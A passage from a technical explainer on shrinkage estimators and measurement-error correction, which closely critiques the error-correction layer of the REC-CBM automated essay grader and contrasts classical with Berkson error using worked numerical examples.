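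### Structural assumptions

Factor analysis replaces the second measurement with an assumption about Σ, namely that a few hidden factors account for everything the concepts have in common. It assigns the rest of each concept's variance to a diagonal matrix. *Hidden Factor estimation in Dynamic Generalized Factor Analysis Models* (2022) notes that data cannot be split uniquely into signal and noise without some such extra assumption.

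With three concepts and one factor, simple arithmetic can split a concept's score variance into the part due to the factor and the part due to noise. Suppose the covariance is 0.032 between organisation and evidence, 0.024 between organisation and clarity, and 0.024 between evidence and clarity. The factor then accounts for 0.032 × 0.024 / 0.024 = 0.032 of the variance in organisation scores. If the total variance of those scores is 0.050, the remaining 0.018 appears to be noise.

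In the earlier example, however, the noise variance of organisation was 0.010. The other 0.008 is real variation in organisation that is unrelated to evidence or clarity. Factor analysis can't distinguish this variation from noise, so a correction that uses its estimates would remove some of what makes organisation a separate concept.

The number of factors also has to be small. Zhao and colleagues use seven or eight concepts, depending on the data set. Counting equations and unknowns shows that seven concepts allow at most three factors and eight allow at most four. *Certifiably Optimal Low Rank Factor Analysis* (2016) calls the assumption of few factors fairly stringent, and cites a 1958 argument by the psychologist Louis Guttman that psychometric data often violate it. At the other extreme, if the concepts are unrelated, Σ is diagonal, like the noise covariance, and the method cannot separate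 the two.

A model builder with no second measurement and no credible structure can still try a range of noise variances and see how much the results change. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* recommends this for medical studies without validation data, with the range taken from earlier research or expert knowledge.

### Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator

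Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the same noisy data they then correct. One version maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores after averaging over the unknown latent values. This probability depends only on μ and V, so it can't determine how V divides between the prior variance τ² and the noise variance σ². If σ² is known, the most likely τ² is V − σ². For example, if V is 0.06 and σ² is 0.02, the most likely τ² is 0.04.

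The best-known result of this kind is the James–Stein estimator. For N scores of one concept with average s̄, it replaces each score s by

s̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ² / S)(s − s̄),

where S is the sum of the squared distances from s̄. Since S/N estimates τ² + σ², the factor in front of (s − s̄) is an estimate of the reliability. The 3 is a small adjustment for estimating the mean and variance from the same scores.

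The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* applies the formula to 18 baseball players, using their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. The total squared error was 28% of the error from using the early averages unchanged. Roberto Clemente had hit 0.400, the formula predicted 0.294, and he went on to hit 0.346.

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for at least four scores with Gaussian errors, the estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw scores whatever the true values are, so they don't need to follow a Gaussian prior or any other. The guarantee covers only the total, so the error on an individual score can increase. In the chapter's simulation with ten true values, one of them far from the rest, shrinkage cut the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but raised the outlier's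 error from 1.08 to 2.04.

The guarantee also assumes that σ² is known. For the baseball players, the noise variance can be calculated from a formula for counting hits in 45 attempts, but concept scores have no such formula. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) covers the case where the noise is unknown, and its model relies on several observations of each unit.

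Stein's unbiased risk estimate has the same limitation. It estimates a rule's squared error without the true values, which sounds impossible. The trick is to start from the distance between the estimate ẑ and the observed score, then allow for the noise they have in common:

E[(ẑ − z)²] = E[(s − ẑ)²] − σ² + 2 Cov(ẑ, s),

where the covariance is over the noise, with z held fixed. Under the rule ẑ = μ + b(s − μ), an error in the score passes into the estimate multiplied by b, so the covariance is bσ². For Gaussian noise, Stein showed that the same expression works for smooth nonlinear rules, with the average slope of the rule in place of b. The estimated error of the linear rule is

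(1 − b)²V − σ² + 2bσ².

With V = 0.06 and σ² = 0.02, this is smallest at b = 2/3, where it equals 0.0133, as it should. But if someone enters 0.01 for σ², the minimum moves to b = 0.83, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

### The cost of a wrong noise variance

Using a shrinkage factor a in place of ρ moves the estimate away from the posterior mean by (a − ρ)(s − μ). By the earlier proof, the extra error is the average square of this distance:

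extra error = (a − ρ)² × (τ² + σ²).

Leaving the scores uncorrected is the same as setting the shrinkage factor a to 1. Shrinking therefore beats no correction only if a is closer than 1 to the reliability ρ, so a must lie between 2ρ − 1 and 1. This range narrows as the scores become more reliable. At a reliability of 0.95, the lower limit is 0.90, so a factor of 0.89 is worse than no correction.

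The condition is easier to remember in terms of noise. If the score variance is right, a equals 1 minus the ratio of the assumed noise variance to the score variance. The correction then helps as long as the assumed noise variance is above zero and less than twice the true noise variance. The table shows this for a score variance of 0.06 and a true noise variance of 0.02.

| Assumed noise variance | Shrinkage factor a | A score of 0.9 becomes | Expected squared error |
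|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.0200 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.0150 |
| 0.02 (correct) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.0133 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.0150 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.0200 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.0283 |

Assuming half the true noise variance still gives three-quarters of the possible benefit, and underestimating the variance never makes the scores worse than the raw ones. Someone unsure of the noise variance should therefore lean toward a low estimate.

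The same rule holds for each concept in a joint correction. Because A = I − DV⁻¹, the row of A for organisation depends on V and the noise variance of organisation, but not on the noise variance of evidence. In the two-concept example, assuming a noise variance of 0.03 for organisation when the true value is 0.01 raises its expected squared error from 0.010 for the raw score to 0.018. Assuming 0.02 for evidence when the true value is 0.04 still reduces its error from 0.040 to 0.020.

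### The cost of a wrong prior mean

If the correction shrinks toward m instead of the true mean μ, every corrected score shifts by (1 − a)(m − μ). The extra error is the square of that shift:

extra error = (1 − a)²(μ − m)².

Using the wrong prior mean can add much more error than the correction was meant to remove. In the one-concept example, with a = 2/3 and a true mean of 0.6, a prior mean of 0 adds (1/3)² × 0.6² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. This brings it to 0.053, compared with 0.020 for the raw scores. An average essay's score drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

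Zhao and colleagues fix the prior mean at zero, although their scores lie between 0 and 1. Their model learns the rest of the prior from data, which can limit the harm from the wrong mean. To make values around 0.6 plausible under a mean of zero, the prior variance has to grow from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.6² = 0.40. The factor a then rises to 0.40 / 0.42 = 0.95, so the correction does little harm but also removes almost no noise, and the expected squared error is 0.019.

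A zero mean can add less error when there are several concepts. If the refitted prior also includes the covariances, organisation and evidence appear to have a correlation of 0.98, because both are usually far above zero. The organisation score then partly compensates for the missing mean. In the two-concept example, the expected squared error for evidence is 0.015, compared with 0.013 under the correct prior and 0.040 with no correction.

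There is little reason to accept even this loss. *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) describes setting the prior mean to zero, to the average of the data, or to a value chosen together with the amount of shrinkage. Zhang and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Empirical Bayes, SURE and Sparse Normal Mean Models*, choose such a value by marginal likelihood or by Stein's risk estimate. The plain average is good enough for the essay grader, because with 100 essays its error adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error. But any overall leniency in the scores also shifts the average, and only trusted labels could reveal it.

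### Estimating a whole covariance matrix

V is also an estimate, and for K concepts it contains K(K + 1)/2 separate numbers, or 36 for eight concepts. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris extended the James–Stein estimator to this case in 1972. Matsuda (2022), in *Adapting to general quadratic loss via singular value shrinkage*, gives their formula for n cases whose noise variances are known and rescaled to 1. If X is the n-by-K table of scores, measured from the prior mean, the estimated correction matrix is

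I − (n − K − 1)(XᵀX)⁻¹.

The formula uses n − K − 1 instead of n because the inverse of XᵀX/n, the estimate of V, is too large on average. With eight concepts and 30 essays, using n would overstate the share of noise by 43%.

Averaging Matsuda's error formula over a Gaussian prior gives the cost of estimating V. For unrelated concepts with the same reliability and noise variance, the extra expected squared error per score is

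((K + 1) / n) × (1 − ρ)σ².

With eight concepts, a reliability of 2/3 and a noise variance of 0.02, the best possible error is 0.0133, and estimating the prior from 30 essays adds 0.002 to it. The smallest data set that Zhao and colleagues use has 2,273 answers, about 1,590 of them for training. Estimating the prior from those 1,590 adds only 0.00004. Assuming a noise variance of 0.03 when the true value is 0.02 adds 0.0017, about forty times as much, and more essays would not reduce it.

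## An error-correction layer in an automated grader

Zhao and colleagues' grader learns the prior and the noise variances during training, mainly from how well they help predict grades. The model, REC-CBM ("rubric-aware error-correction concept bottleneck model"), reads a written answer, scores seven or eight rubric concepts, corrects the scores and computes a grade from the corrected ones. *EssayCBM* (2025), an earlier grader from the same university, also computed grades from eight concept scores. REC-CBM adds three things to a standard concept bottleneck model: a separate reading of the text for each concept, a loss that rewards ranking answers correctly, and the Gaussian correction.

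### From text to concept scores

The model receives the question, the student's answer and any reference answer or rubric as one text of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A text encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, turns each token into 768 numbers.

REC-CBM computes a separate weighted average of these numbers across the tokens for each concept, whereas a standard concept bottleneck model would compute every concept score from one shared summary. REC-CBM learns a "query" for each concept, also 768 numbers long, and gives more weight to tokens that match it closely. In an answer about linked lists, for example, it gave high weight to the words "sequence of nodes" for factual correctness.

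A linear classifier then assigns a probability to each rubric level, and the concept score is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. If levels 1, 2 and 3 get probabilities of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, the score is 2.70.

This part of the model has two training losses. The concept loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled level. It does not depend on the order of the levels, so if the label is 3, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on level 1 or level 2.

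The ranking loss supplies the missing order. For two answers with different labels on a concept, let d be the score of the answer with the higher label minus the score of the other. The loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(−d)).

The loss is 0.47 if the better answer scores half a level higher than the other and 0.97 if it scores half a level lower. The model averages this loss over all such pairs in each batch of eight answers.

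Zhao and colleagues call this step calibration, but it concerns the order of the scores, not whether each score matches the average true value of the answers that receive it. It can even worsen that match, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, from 0.31 at one level to 0.13 at two, even if the labels are only one level apart. Only the concept loss limits this exaggeration.

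### The correction layer

The correction layer rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and applies the precision form of the correction with the prior mean set to zero:

corrected scores = (Ω + D⁻¹)⁻¹D⁻¹s.

The model learns both Ω and D, but not every matrix is a valid precision matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore write

Ω = LLᵀ + εI,

where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, Lᵀ is its transpose, I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.0001. A product of the form LLᵀ can never imply a negative variance, and the small added term ensures that Ω has an inverse. They write each noise variance as e^η, which is positive for any η. The training algorithm can then adjust L and η freely without producing an impossible prior or a negative noise variance.

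A linear prediction head turns the corrected scores into one number per grade, and the model picks the grade with the largest number. With eight concepts and six grades, L has 36 adjustable entries, the noise variances add 8 and the head adds 48, for a total of only 92 parameters, apart from any constant terms in the head.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the encoder, queries and classifiers learn from the concept loss and the ranking loss. Zhao and colleagues then freeze them, so that training on grades can't change what the concept scores mean. In the second stage, the correction layer and the head learn from three losses:

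- The task loss is the cross-entropy of the grade, with a weight of 1.
- The denoising loss is the average squared distance between the corrected scores and the concept labels, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 in the best settings.
- The sparsity loss is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of L below the diagonal, with a weight of 0.005. It discourages links between concepts.

The second stage trains D and Ω as parameters of a linear map to reduce the three losses. None of these losses is the likelihood of the scores under the Gaussian model, so D need not equal the actual noise variance, and Ω need not describe how the latent values vary.

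The denoising loss is the closest match to the theory. It is the least-squares regression of labels on scores described earlier, without a constant term. Used alone, it could find a good linear correction if the label errors were independent of the score errors. But the task loss is weighted five to ten times as heavily and barely constrains the correction, because a linear head can undo any rescaling of its inputs. Zhao and colleagues also choose the final version of each model by its grade F1 on validation data, not by the accuracy of its corrected scores.

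The sparsity loss acts on L, but the links between concepts are in Ω, and a zero in L doesn't guarantee a zero in Ω. For example, if the second and third concepts each have a nonzero entry in the first column of L, Ω links them even when L has a zero for that pair. The order of the concepts in the rubric therefore partly determines which links the loss discourages.

### Answers, essays and their labels

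Zhao and colleagues tested REC-CBM on three public collections. Mohler contains short answers to introductory computer science questions, graded from 0 to 5. ASAP 2.0 contains argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. MOCHA contains answers to reading-comprehension questions.

Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) built the MOCHA dataset to evaluate question-answering software, and its answers are not student work. They generated most of the answers with language models such as GPT-2, or by translating correct answers into another language and back. Crowd workers then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues report 31,069 answers, the size of MOCHA's original training portion, so they probably divided that portion again for their own tests. If so, most of the answers they used have a rating from only one crowd worker, because Chen and colleagues collected extra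 ratings only for the validation and test portions.

None of the collections had concept labels. Three experts wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the labels, and the experts reviewed them and settled inconsistent cases by discussion and majority vote. The collections need about 374,000 concept labels, which is a lot for three people to review. Zhao and colleagues don't say how often the experts changed a draft label. That rate would have been useful evidence about label noise.

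The instructions to the two language models also introduce a downward bias, because the models must choose the lower level when the evidence falls between two adjacent ones. Any resulting errors that remain after the review are systematic, whereas the Gaussian model assumes that errors average zero. The denoising loss would pull corrected scores toward these low labels.

In *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, Ormerod and Kehat (2025) report that the ASAP 2.0 training essays average 376 words, so many of them exceed 512 tokens. They argue that a model can't faithfully judge an essay's organisation when the end has been cut off. Yet in their own tests, a model limited to 512 tokens agreed with human graders almost as well (0.790) as the best model that could read more (0.798). Accurate grades are therefore weak evidence that a model has scored organisation correctly.

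### Grades and concept scores

Zhao and colleagues built REC-CBM on five encoders (BERT, BART, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5-Base) and compared it with four other concept bottleneck models on three collections. REC-CBM had the best grade accuracy and grade F1 in all 15 combinations of encoder and collection.

For each grade, F1 combines the share of answers given that grade that deserve it with the share of answers deserving it that receive it. The version used here averages over grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa, which had the best results on ASAP 2.0 and MOCHA, and the median gain over all five encoders.

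| | Mohler | ASAP 2.0 | MOCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers or essays | 2,273 | 17,292 | 31,069 |
| Concepts | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Levels per concept | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Grade F1, RoBERTa without concepts | 0.563 | 0.526 | 0.514 |
| Grade F1, standard bottleneck model | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.513 |
| Grade F1, REC-CBM | 0.570 | 0.545 | 0.530 |
| Median gain over the standard bottleneck model, in points | 6.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

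The gain on Mohler ranges from 1.2 points with RoBERTa to 31.7 with GPT-2, where the standard model reached only 0.298. The Mohler test set has only about 227 answers, so a single answer changes accuracy by 0.4 points. Each result is an average over five training runs, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed, so each small gain can't be assumed reliable. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall advantage, because the method won all 15 comparisons, even though the five encoders share the same test answers.

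REC-CBM also did well against the same encoders trained to predict grades directly. Its F1 was higher in 12 of the 15 comparisons in the published results, although Zhao and colleagues count 11. Predicting through concepts therefore reduced performance little or not at all, as Koh and colleagues had found for x-rays and birds.

The comparison with prompted language models is much less informative. Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, which were small models even in 2024. On Mohler, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right grade only 7% of the time. Guessing at random among six grades would be right about 17% of the time, so the model probably misinterpreted the grading scale or the task.

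Newer models do better, but they still often miss the exact grade when given no examples. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays. The models matched the human grade on 36–49% of essays, compared with 60–64% for REC-CBM on its own test essays. The main problem was their use of the scale, with 97% of their grades at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human grades.

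Rangel and Davalos also calculated quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. The best open-weight model scored 0.604, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 on a sample of 50 essays. Two human graders agree at 0.745. When they used 100 human-graded essays to rescale the average score from three open models and combined the result with essay length, agreement rose to 0.758.

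REC-CBM can't be placed on this scale because Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, which treat a grade that is wrong by one level the same as a grade that is wrong by five. For this reason, *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a collection of 14 grading benchmarks, uses weighted kappa as its main measure of agreement.

Trained and prompted graders may now perform similarly. On the 500 critical-thinking essays in *When Rubrics Change* (2026), the best trained open model beat a prompted GPT-5-mini by 2.1% in F1 and trailed GPT-5 by 1.9%.

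REC-CBM also improved concept F1, with median gains over the standard bottleneck model of 2.3 points on Mohler, 3.1 on ASAP 2.0 and 2.6 on MOCHA. The correction probably did not contribute to these gains, because concept F1 requires a choice of rubric level, which the classifiers make in the first stage, before the correction layer exists.

### The correction layer's share of the gain

Zhao and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing the separate queries, the ranking loss and the correction layer, alone and in combination. Removing the queries caused the largest decline, and removing either of the others caused "smaller but consistent declines". They report that removing any one part lowered grade accuracy on at least two of the three collections, and that the correction layer brought a consistent gain on all three when the other two parts were present. The median gain of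 6.3 points on Mohler therefore comes from all the parts together, and the correction accounts for only a small part of it.

Even this small contribution isn't clear evidence of better concept scores. The correction layer also adds a second training stage, a separate learning rate and a loss that reuses the concept labels, any of which could change the grades slightly.

On MOCHA, adding only the correction layer to the standard model nearly halved grade accuracy, according to the main text, though the appendix gives F1 as the measure that fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the concept scores were almost uninformative without the other two parts, and that MOCHA's three-level rubric was too coarse.

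Neither explanation is convincing. The standard bottleneck model also lacks the other two parts, yet it graded 58–63% of MOCHA answers correctly. Mohler also has a three-level rubric, but accuracy had no similar drop there. If accuracy on MOCHA did halve, it fell to roughly a third, well below the 47% of CB-LLM, a competing model that gave almost every answer the same grade. A linear correction that the head can undo shouldn't cause such a large drop, so the most likely cause is a failure in training.

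Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of concepts. Grade F1 rose steeply up to about four concepts and then levelled off, although the rubrics have seven or eight. Several concept scores could therefore be quite wrong with little effect on the grades, so grade accuracy is a limited measure of how well the correction works.

### One answer followed through the model

The most direct evidence of what the layer does is a single Mohler answer. The question was "What is a linked list?", and the student described a sequence of nodes with pointers to the next or previous ones. The BERT version of REC-CBM gave the answer a grade of 4 with a probability of 0.863, and the human grader also gave it a 4.

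Zhao and colleagues report four of its concept scores before and after correction. The last column of the table shows the corrected scores converted back to the rubric's scale of 1 to 3.

| Concept | Rubric level before | Score | Corrected score | Ratio | Rubric level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.91 | 0.954 | 0.485 | 0.508 | 1.97 |
| Relevance | 2.89 | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.510 | 1.96 |
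| Terminology | 2.86 | 0.929 | 0.472 | 0.508 | 1.94 |
| Elaboration | 1.81 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.501 | 1.40 |

Zhao and colleagues write that they divided the rubric levels by 3, but that would turn the fluency level of 2.907 into 0.969, not the published 0.954. The published scores fit (level − 1) / 2, which gives 0.954 for fluency and 0.403 for elaboration. This formula also agrees with their general definition, in which the lowest level counts as 0.

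On the rubric's scale, the correction lowers fluency from "fluent and readable" to "somewhat readable", and elaboration from near "limited elaboration" to closer to "no elaboration". A teacher who read the corrected scores as rubric levels would think the answer was average, although the classifiers, and probably the annotators, scored it as good.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the shrinkage prevents any one concept from dominating the grade. Multiplying every score by about 0.51 can't do that, because it leaves their proportions unchanged: the fluency score is 2.4 times the elaboration score both before and after the correction. Larger weights in the head can also offset the smaller scores. Elaboration adds 0.49 to the total for grade 4 with a weight of 2.43 on its corrected score, and a weight of 1.22 on its uncorrected score would add the same amount.

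A factor of 0.51 is also hard to explain as an estimate of reliability. It would mean the noise variance is about as large as the prior variance for all four concepts. In the essay grader, fitting a zero-mean prior to the data gave a factor of 0.95, because scores far above zero make the fitted prior variance large.

The denoising loss should likewise have pushed the factor up. If the fluency label was the top level (1.0 after rescaling), the correction increased the squared error from 0.002 to 0.265. But the factor stayed near one half.

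One possible explanation is that training barely changed the layer. If L starts as the identity matrix and every η starts at zero, all precisions and noise variances equal 1, and the correction multiplies every score by 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Zhao and colleagues don't state their starting values, so this is only an inference from the numbers. Precisions and noise variances of 1 can't describe the scores well, because they imply an average squared score of 2, and scores between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1.

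Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the precisions and noise variances are roughly equal across concepts "on this instance", but Ω and D are the same for every answer. If the precisions and noise variances are roughly equal across concepts and there are no strong links, the layer multiplies every answer's scores by about one half.

### The learned links between concepts

Zhao and colleagues do report strong links, from the same trained model. They describe them as partial correlations, meaning the correlation that remains between two concepts after accounting for all the others. For two concepts i and j, it is

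−Ω_ij / √(Ω_ii Ω_jj).

The strongest link is −0.63, between elaboration and fluency. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off in which, among answers with equally good content, those with more elaboration tend to be less fluent. Other links include 0.36 between relevance and fluency, and −0.31 between depth of understanding and elaboration.

A link of −0.63 should be obvious in the corrected scores. Consider elaboration and fluency alone, with equal precisions and with the noise variance that would halve each score if they were unrelated. Adding the link changes the correction matrix to

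- elaboration: 0.555 × elaboration − 0.175 × fluency
- fluency: 0.555 × fluency − 0.175 × elaboration.

For the linked-list answer, the high fluency score would lower elaboration to (0.555 × 0.403) − (0.175 × 0.954) = 0.06, instead of the reported 0.202. The link between depth and elaboration would lower elaboration further, since the answer also scored high for depth.

Positive links with other concepts, or unequal noise variances, could cancel this effect, but only an almost exact cancellation would leave all four ratios between 0.50 and 0.51. That cancellation would fail for an answer with different scores. The starting-value explanation is also inconsistent with the reported links, because an identity matrix has none. The worked case and the reported partial correlations are therefore difficult to reconcile, and one of them may contain an error. Publishing the correction matrix would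 settle the question.

The reported links have another problem as evidence. Zhao and colleagues compare the ordinary correlations among the labels, which are mostly large, with the learned partial correlations, which are mostly below 0.3. They attribute the difference to the sparsity loss. But partial correlations among closely related concepts are small anyway. Six of the Mohler concepts have label correlations between 0.52 and 0.89. If all of those correlations were 0.75, every partial correlation among the six would be

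0.75 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.19,

with no training and no sparsity loss. A fair comparison would use the partial correlations of the labels themselves.

Zhao and colleagues also make a mistake in the comparison. They state that every correlation among the labels is at least 0.1 in size, but they give the one between elaboration and fluency as −0.04.

### What the optimality proof covers

Zhao and colleagues support the correction with Proposition 1, which states that the corrected scores have the smallest expected squared error of any estimate computed from the noisy scores. The proof is the standard argument for the posterior mean.

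The proof is correct, but it assumes that the latent values and errors follow the Gaussian model with exactly the Ω and D in the formula. It doesn't show that concept scores follow this model, or that training on grades finds the right Ω and D. Any choice of Ω and D, including the identity matrix for both, is optimal for some hypothetical set of essays.

Zhao and colleagues don't report the squared error of the concept scores before and after correction, which would show whether the correction reduces error on real answers. They could calculate it, since every test answer has concept labels. Even noisy labels would allow a fair comparison if the label errors were independent of the score errors.

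The linked-list answer allows a rough version of this test. If the labels match the levels the classifiers chose (3 for fluency, relevance and terminology, and 2 for elaboration), the average squared distance from the labels is 0.005 before correction and 0.23 after. A strong answer like this one is an unfavourable case for shrinkage toward zero. The correction could bring scores closer to the labels for weak answers that the model scored too high.

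## Whether a prediction behaves like a measurement

The proof that the correction is optimal assumes that a score equals the latent value plus an independent error. This is roughly true of a bathroom scale, whose error doesn't depend on who steps on it. But a model is trained to predict the labels, and when an essay's text reveals little, the prediction with the smallest expected error is close to the average. A well-trained model's score may therefore already be shrunk toward the average, and shrinking it again would add error.

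### Classical and Berkson error

Statisticians call the first kind of error classical:

s = z + ε, with ε independent of the true value z.

The rival model is Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950:

z = s + u, with u independent of the score s.

The two equations have the same terms but different independence assumptions. Scores vary more than the true values under classical error, because the score is the true value plus noise, and less under Berkson error, because the true value is the score plus noise. *A joint Bayesian framework for missing data and measurement error* (2023) gives the usual example of Berkson error, in which researchers assign one value to every member of a group although the members differ. Labeling each photograph of a crow with the share of crows that have black wings would produce this kind of error.

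*Estimation of a Heterogeneous Demand Function with Berkson Errors* (2018) points out that when survey respondents report their best prediction of an uncertain number, the error is uncorrelated with the number they report. If the error were correlated with that number, they could have made a better prediction.

The same reasoning applies to a calibrated prediction, which equals the average true value among the cases that receive it. If essays scored 0.8 have true values that average 0.8, and likewise for every other score, then the error z − s averages zero at each score. This condition is slightly weaker than full independence, but it is enough for the argument. The posterior mean of the true value given the score is then the score itself, so by the earlier proof no rule that uses only this score can improve on it.

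The Gaussian correction turns classical error into Berkson error. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) explains regression calibration, a standard method in epidemiology, the same way. The method replaces a noisy measurement with the expected true value given that measurement. The replacement still contains error, but it is Berkson error.

We can expect training to produce calibrated scores. Suppose a regression of true values on scores has a slope b other than 1. Replacing each score s by μ + b(s − μ) would then reduce the average squared error by (1 − b)² times the variance of the scores. A network can make that change by rescaling its last layer, so training on squared error should lead to it. Training on cross-entropy similarly favours calibrated probabilities.

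The case for classical error relies on a different account of where the error comes from. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), which concerns variables that researchers extract with machine learning, splits the error into model error, which arises because the fitted function differs from the true one, and measurement noise, which includes the idiosyncratic output of a chatbot. If the total is classical, the standard formulas apply. But this split omits the part of the truth that the model can't recover from its input. A grader that reads only the first 512 tokens of a long essay can't use what the ending would reveal about the essay's organisation, so its best guess will vary less than the truth.

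### What a second shrinkage does

In the one-concept example, shrinking the raw scores by 2/3 gives calibrated scores with a variance of 0.0267 and an expected squared error of 0.0133. Now suppose a model outputs these calibrated scores directly, and someone who takes them for raw measurements multiplies their distances from the mean by 2/3 again. The extra error is

(1 − 2/3)² × 0.0267 = 0.0030,

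which raises the expected squared error to 0.0163. An essay with a calibrated score of 0.80 drops to 0.73, although essays with that score really do average 0.80.

| | Raw score (classical error) | Calibrated score (Berkson error) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores (true values: 0.040) | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Slope of truth on score | 2/3 | 1 |
| Slope of score on truth | 1 | 2/3 |
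| Expected squared error, unchanged | 0.0200 | 0.0133 |
| Expected squared error, shrunk by 2/3 | 0.0133 | 0.0163 |

The two kinds of score rank essays identically and correlate equally with the truth. So measures of ranking, such as the AUC that Penaloza and colleagues report for concepts, can't show whether a score needs shrinking.

Measuring the noise carefully doesn't prevent the mistake and can make it worse. Suppose a model builder compares the calibrated scores with trusted values and finds an average squared difference of 0.0133. If the builder uses this as the noise variance and subtracts it from the score variance of 0.0267, the prior variance comes out at 0.0133. The formula then halves every score's distance from the mean, and the expected squared error rises to 0.020. The measured error is correct, but the formula wrongly assumes that this error inflated the variance of the scores.

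### Two regressions

The table contains two slopes that are easy to confuse. The first comes from regressing the truth on the score, and it estimates how far above average an essay really is for each point it scored above average. For a calibrated score, this slope is 1. The second comes from regressing the score on the truth. For a calibrated score, it equals R², the share of the true variance that the scores explain, which is below 1 for even the best possible predictor unless its predictions are perfect.

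The second slope has led people to suspect that models are faulty when they may not be. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) discusses a common complaint in astronomy that models inferring the properties of stars predict high values too low and low values too high. Noise in the inputs is enough to cause this, even with perfect labels, evenly spread training data and any number of examples. With a single input, the slope of prediction on truth is 0.5 if the noise has the same standard deviation as the true input, and 0.99 if the noise is a tenth as large. Ting's formula for this slope is equivalent to the reliability ρ.

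Neural networks behave the same way. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), a small network learned the relation y = 2x from 1,000 examples with noise added to x. As the noise decreased, the slope of its predictions against the true values rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, close to the formula each time. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights made no difference.

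This experiment is good evidence that a network trained on noisy inputs learns the shrinkage. Ting calls the effect a bias, but like the bias that Brennan found in Kelley's estimates, it appears only when one groups cases by their true values. Applying the true relation y = 2x to the noisy inputs would raise the slope of prediction on truth to 1, but it would also double the expected squared error when noise and signal are equally large.

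The test to run before correcting is therefore to regress trusted labels on the scores:

- A slope near 1 means that the scores need no shrinking.
- A slope below 1 is the factor by which to shrink.
- A slope above 1 means that the scores are too close together and need to be spread out.

The regression should include a constant, because scores that are all too high by the same amount have the right slope but still need a shift. It should also use essays the model did not train on. Comparing the average label with the average score in several score bands also helps, because a straight-line fit can miss errors that cancel, such as scores that are too high at both ends of the scale.

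The same regression can learn the correction from labels. A model builder who fits the correction this way is very unlikely to shrink the scores twice, because least squares will give a factor near 1 if the scores are already calibrated. This risk is greater for someone who assumes a noise variance or estimates it from the size of the errors.

Label noise that is independent of the scores does not bias this test, which regresses the label on the score, but it does bias a regression of the score on the label. If the label noise has a variance of 0.04, the slope of a raw classical score on the label falls from 1 to 0.5, so an uncompressed score looks compressed. The slope of the label on the score stays at 2/3.

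The test needs a moderate number of labels. With 100 essays, each marked by a teacher whose noise variance is 0.02, the slope for a calibrated score has a standard error of about 0.11. That is small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from 2/3, but not from 0.9.

### Satellite estimates of wealth

Satellite estimates of poverty show why someone might stretch predictions instead of shrinking them. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained a network to predict household wealth from satellite images of Africa. Their data included about 69,000 survey clusters of 20 to 30 households each, with wealth on a scale from 0 to 100. On held-out clusters, R² was 0.74 to 0.76. The slope of predicted on observed wealth averaged 0.79, so the model overestimated wealth in poor places and underestimated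 it in rich ones.

The predictions were close to calibrated. Their slope was 0.79, and perfectly calibrated predictions with the same R² would have a slope of about 0.75. The slope in the other direction, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.75 / 0.79 = 0.95 if the predictions have the right average. Shrinking the predictions by the best factor would remove less than 1% of their squared error.

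The compression matters because researchers want to use the wealth map to evaluate aid projects. If a project raises wealth by 10 points, predictions with a slope of 0.79 will show a gain of only 7.9. Pettersson and colleagues therefore fit the line

prediction = k × truth + m

on held-out data and replace each prediction by (prediction − m) / k. With k below 1, this moves predictions away from the mean.

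They tested it on artificial data with 51 known treatment effects between −2 and 2, using predictions with an R² of about 0.5. With the original predictions, the slope of estimated effects on true effects was 0.535. The linear correction brought the slope to 1.008 and reduced the average absolute error of the estimated effects from 0.48 to 0.05. This is strong evidence that the original predictions had too little spread for this purpose, and shrinking them would have moved the estimated effects even closer to zero.

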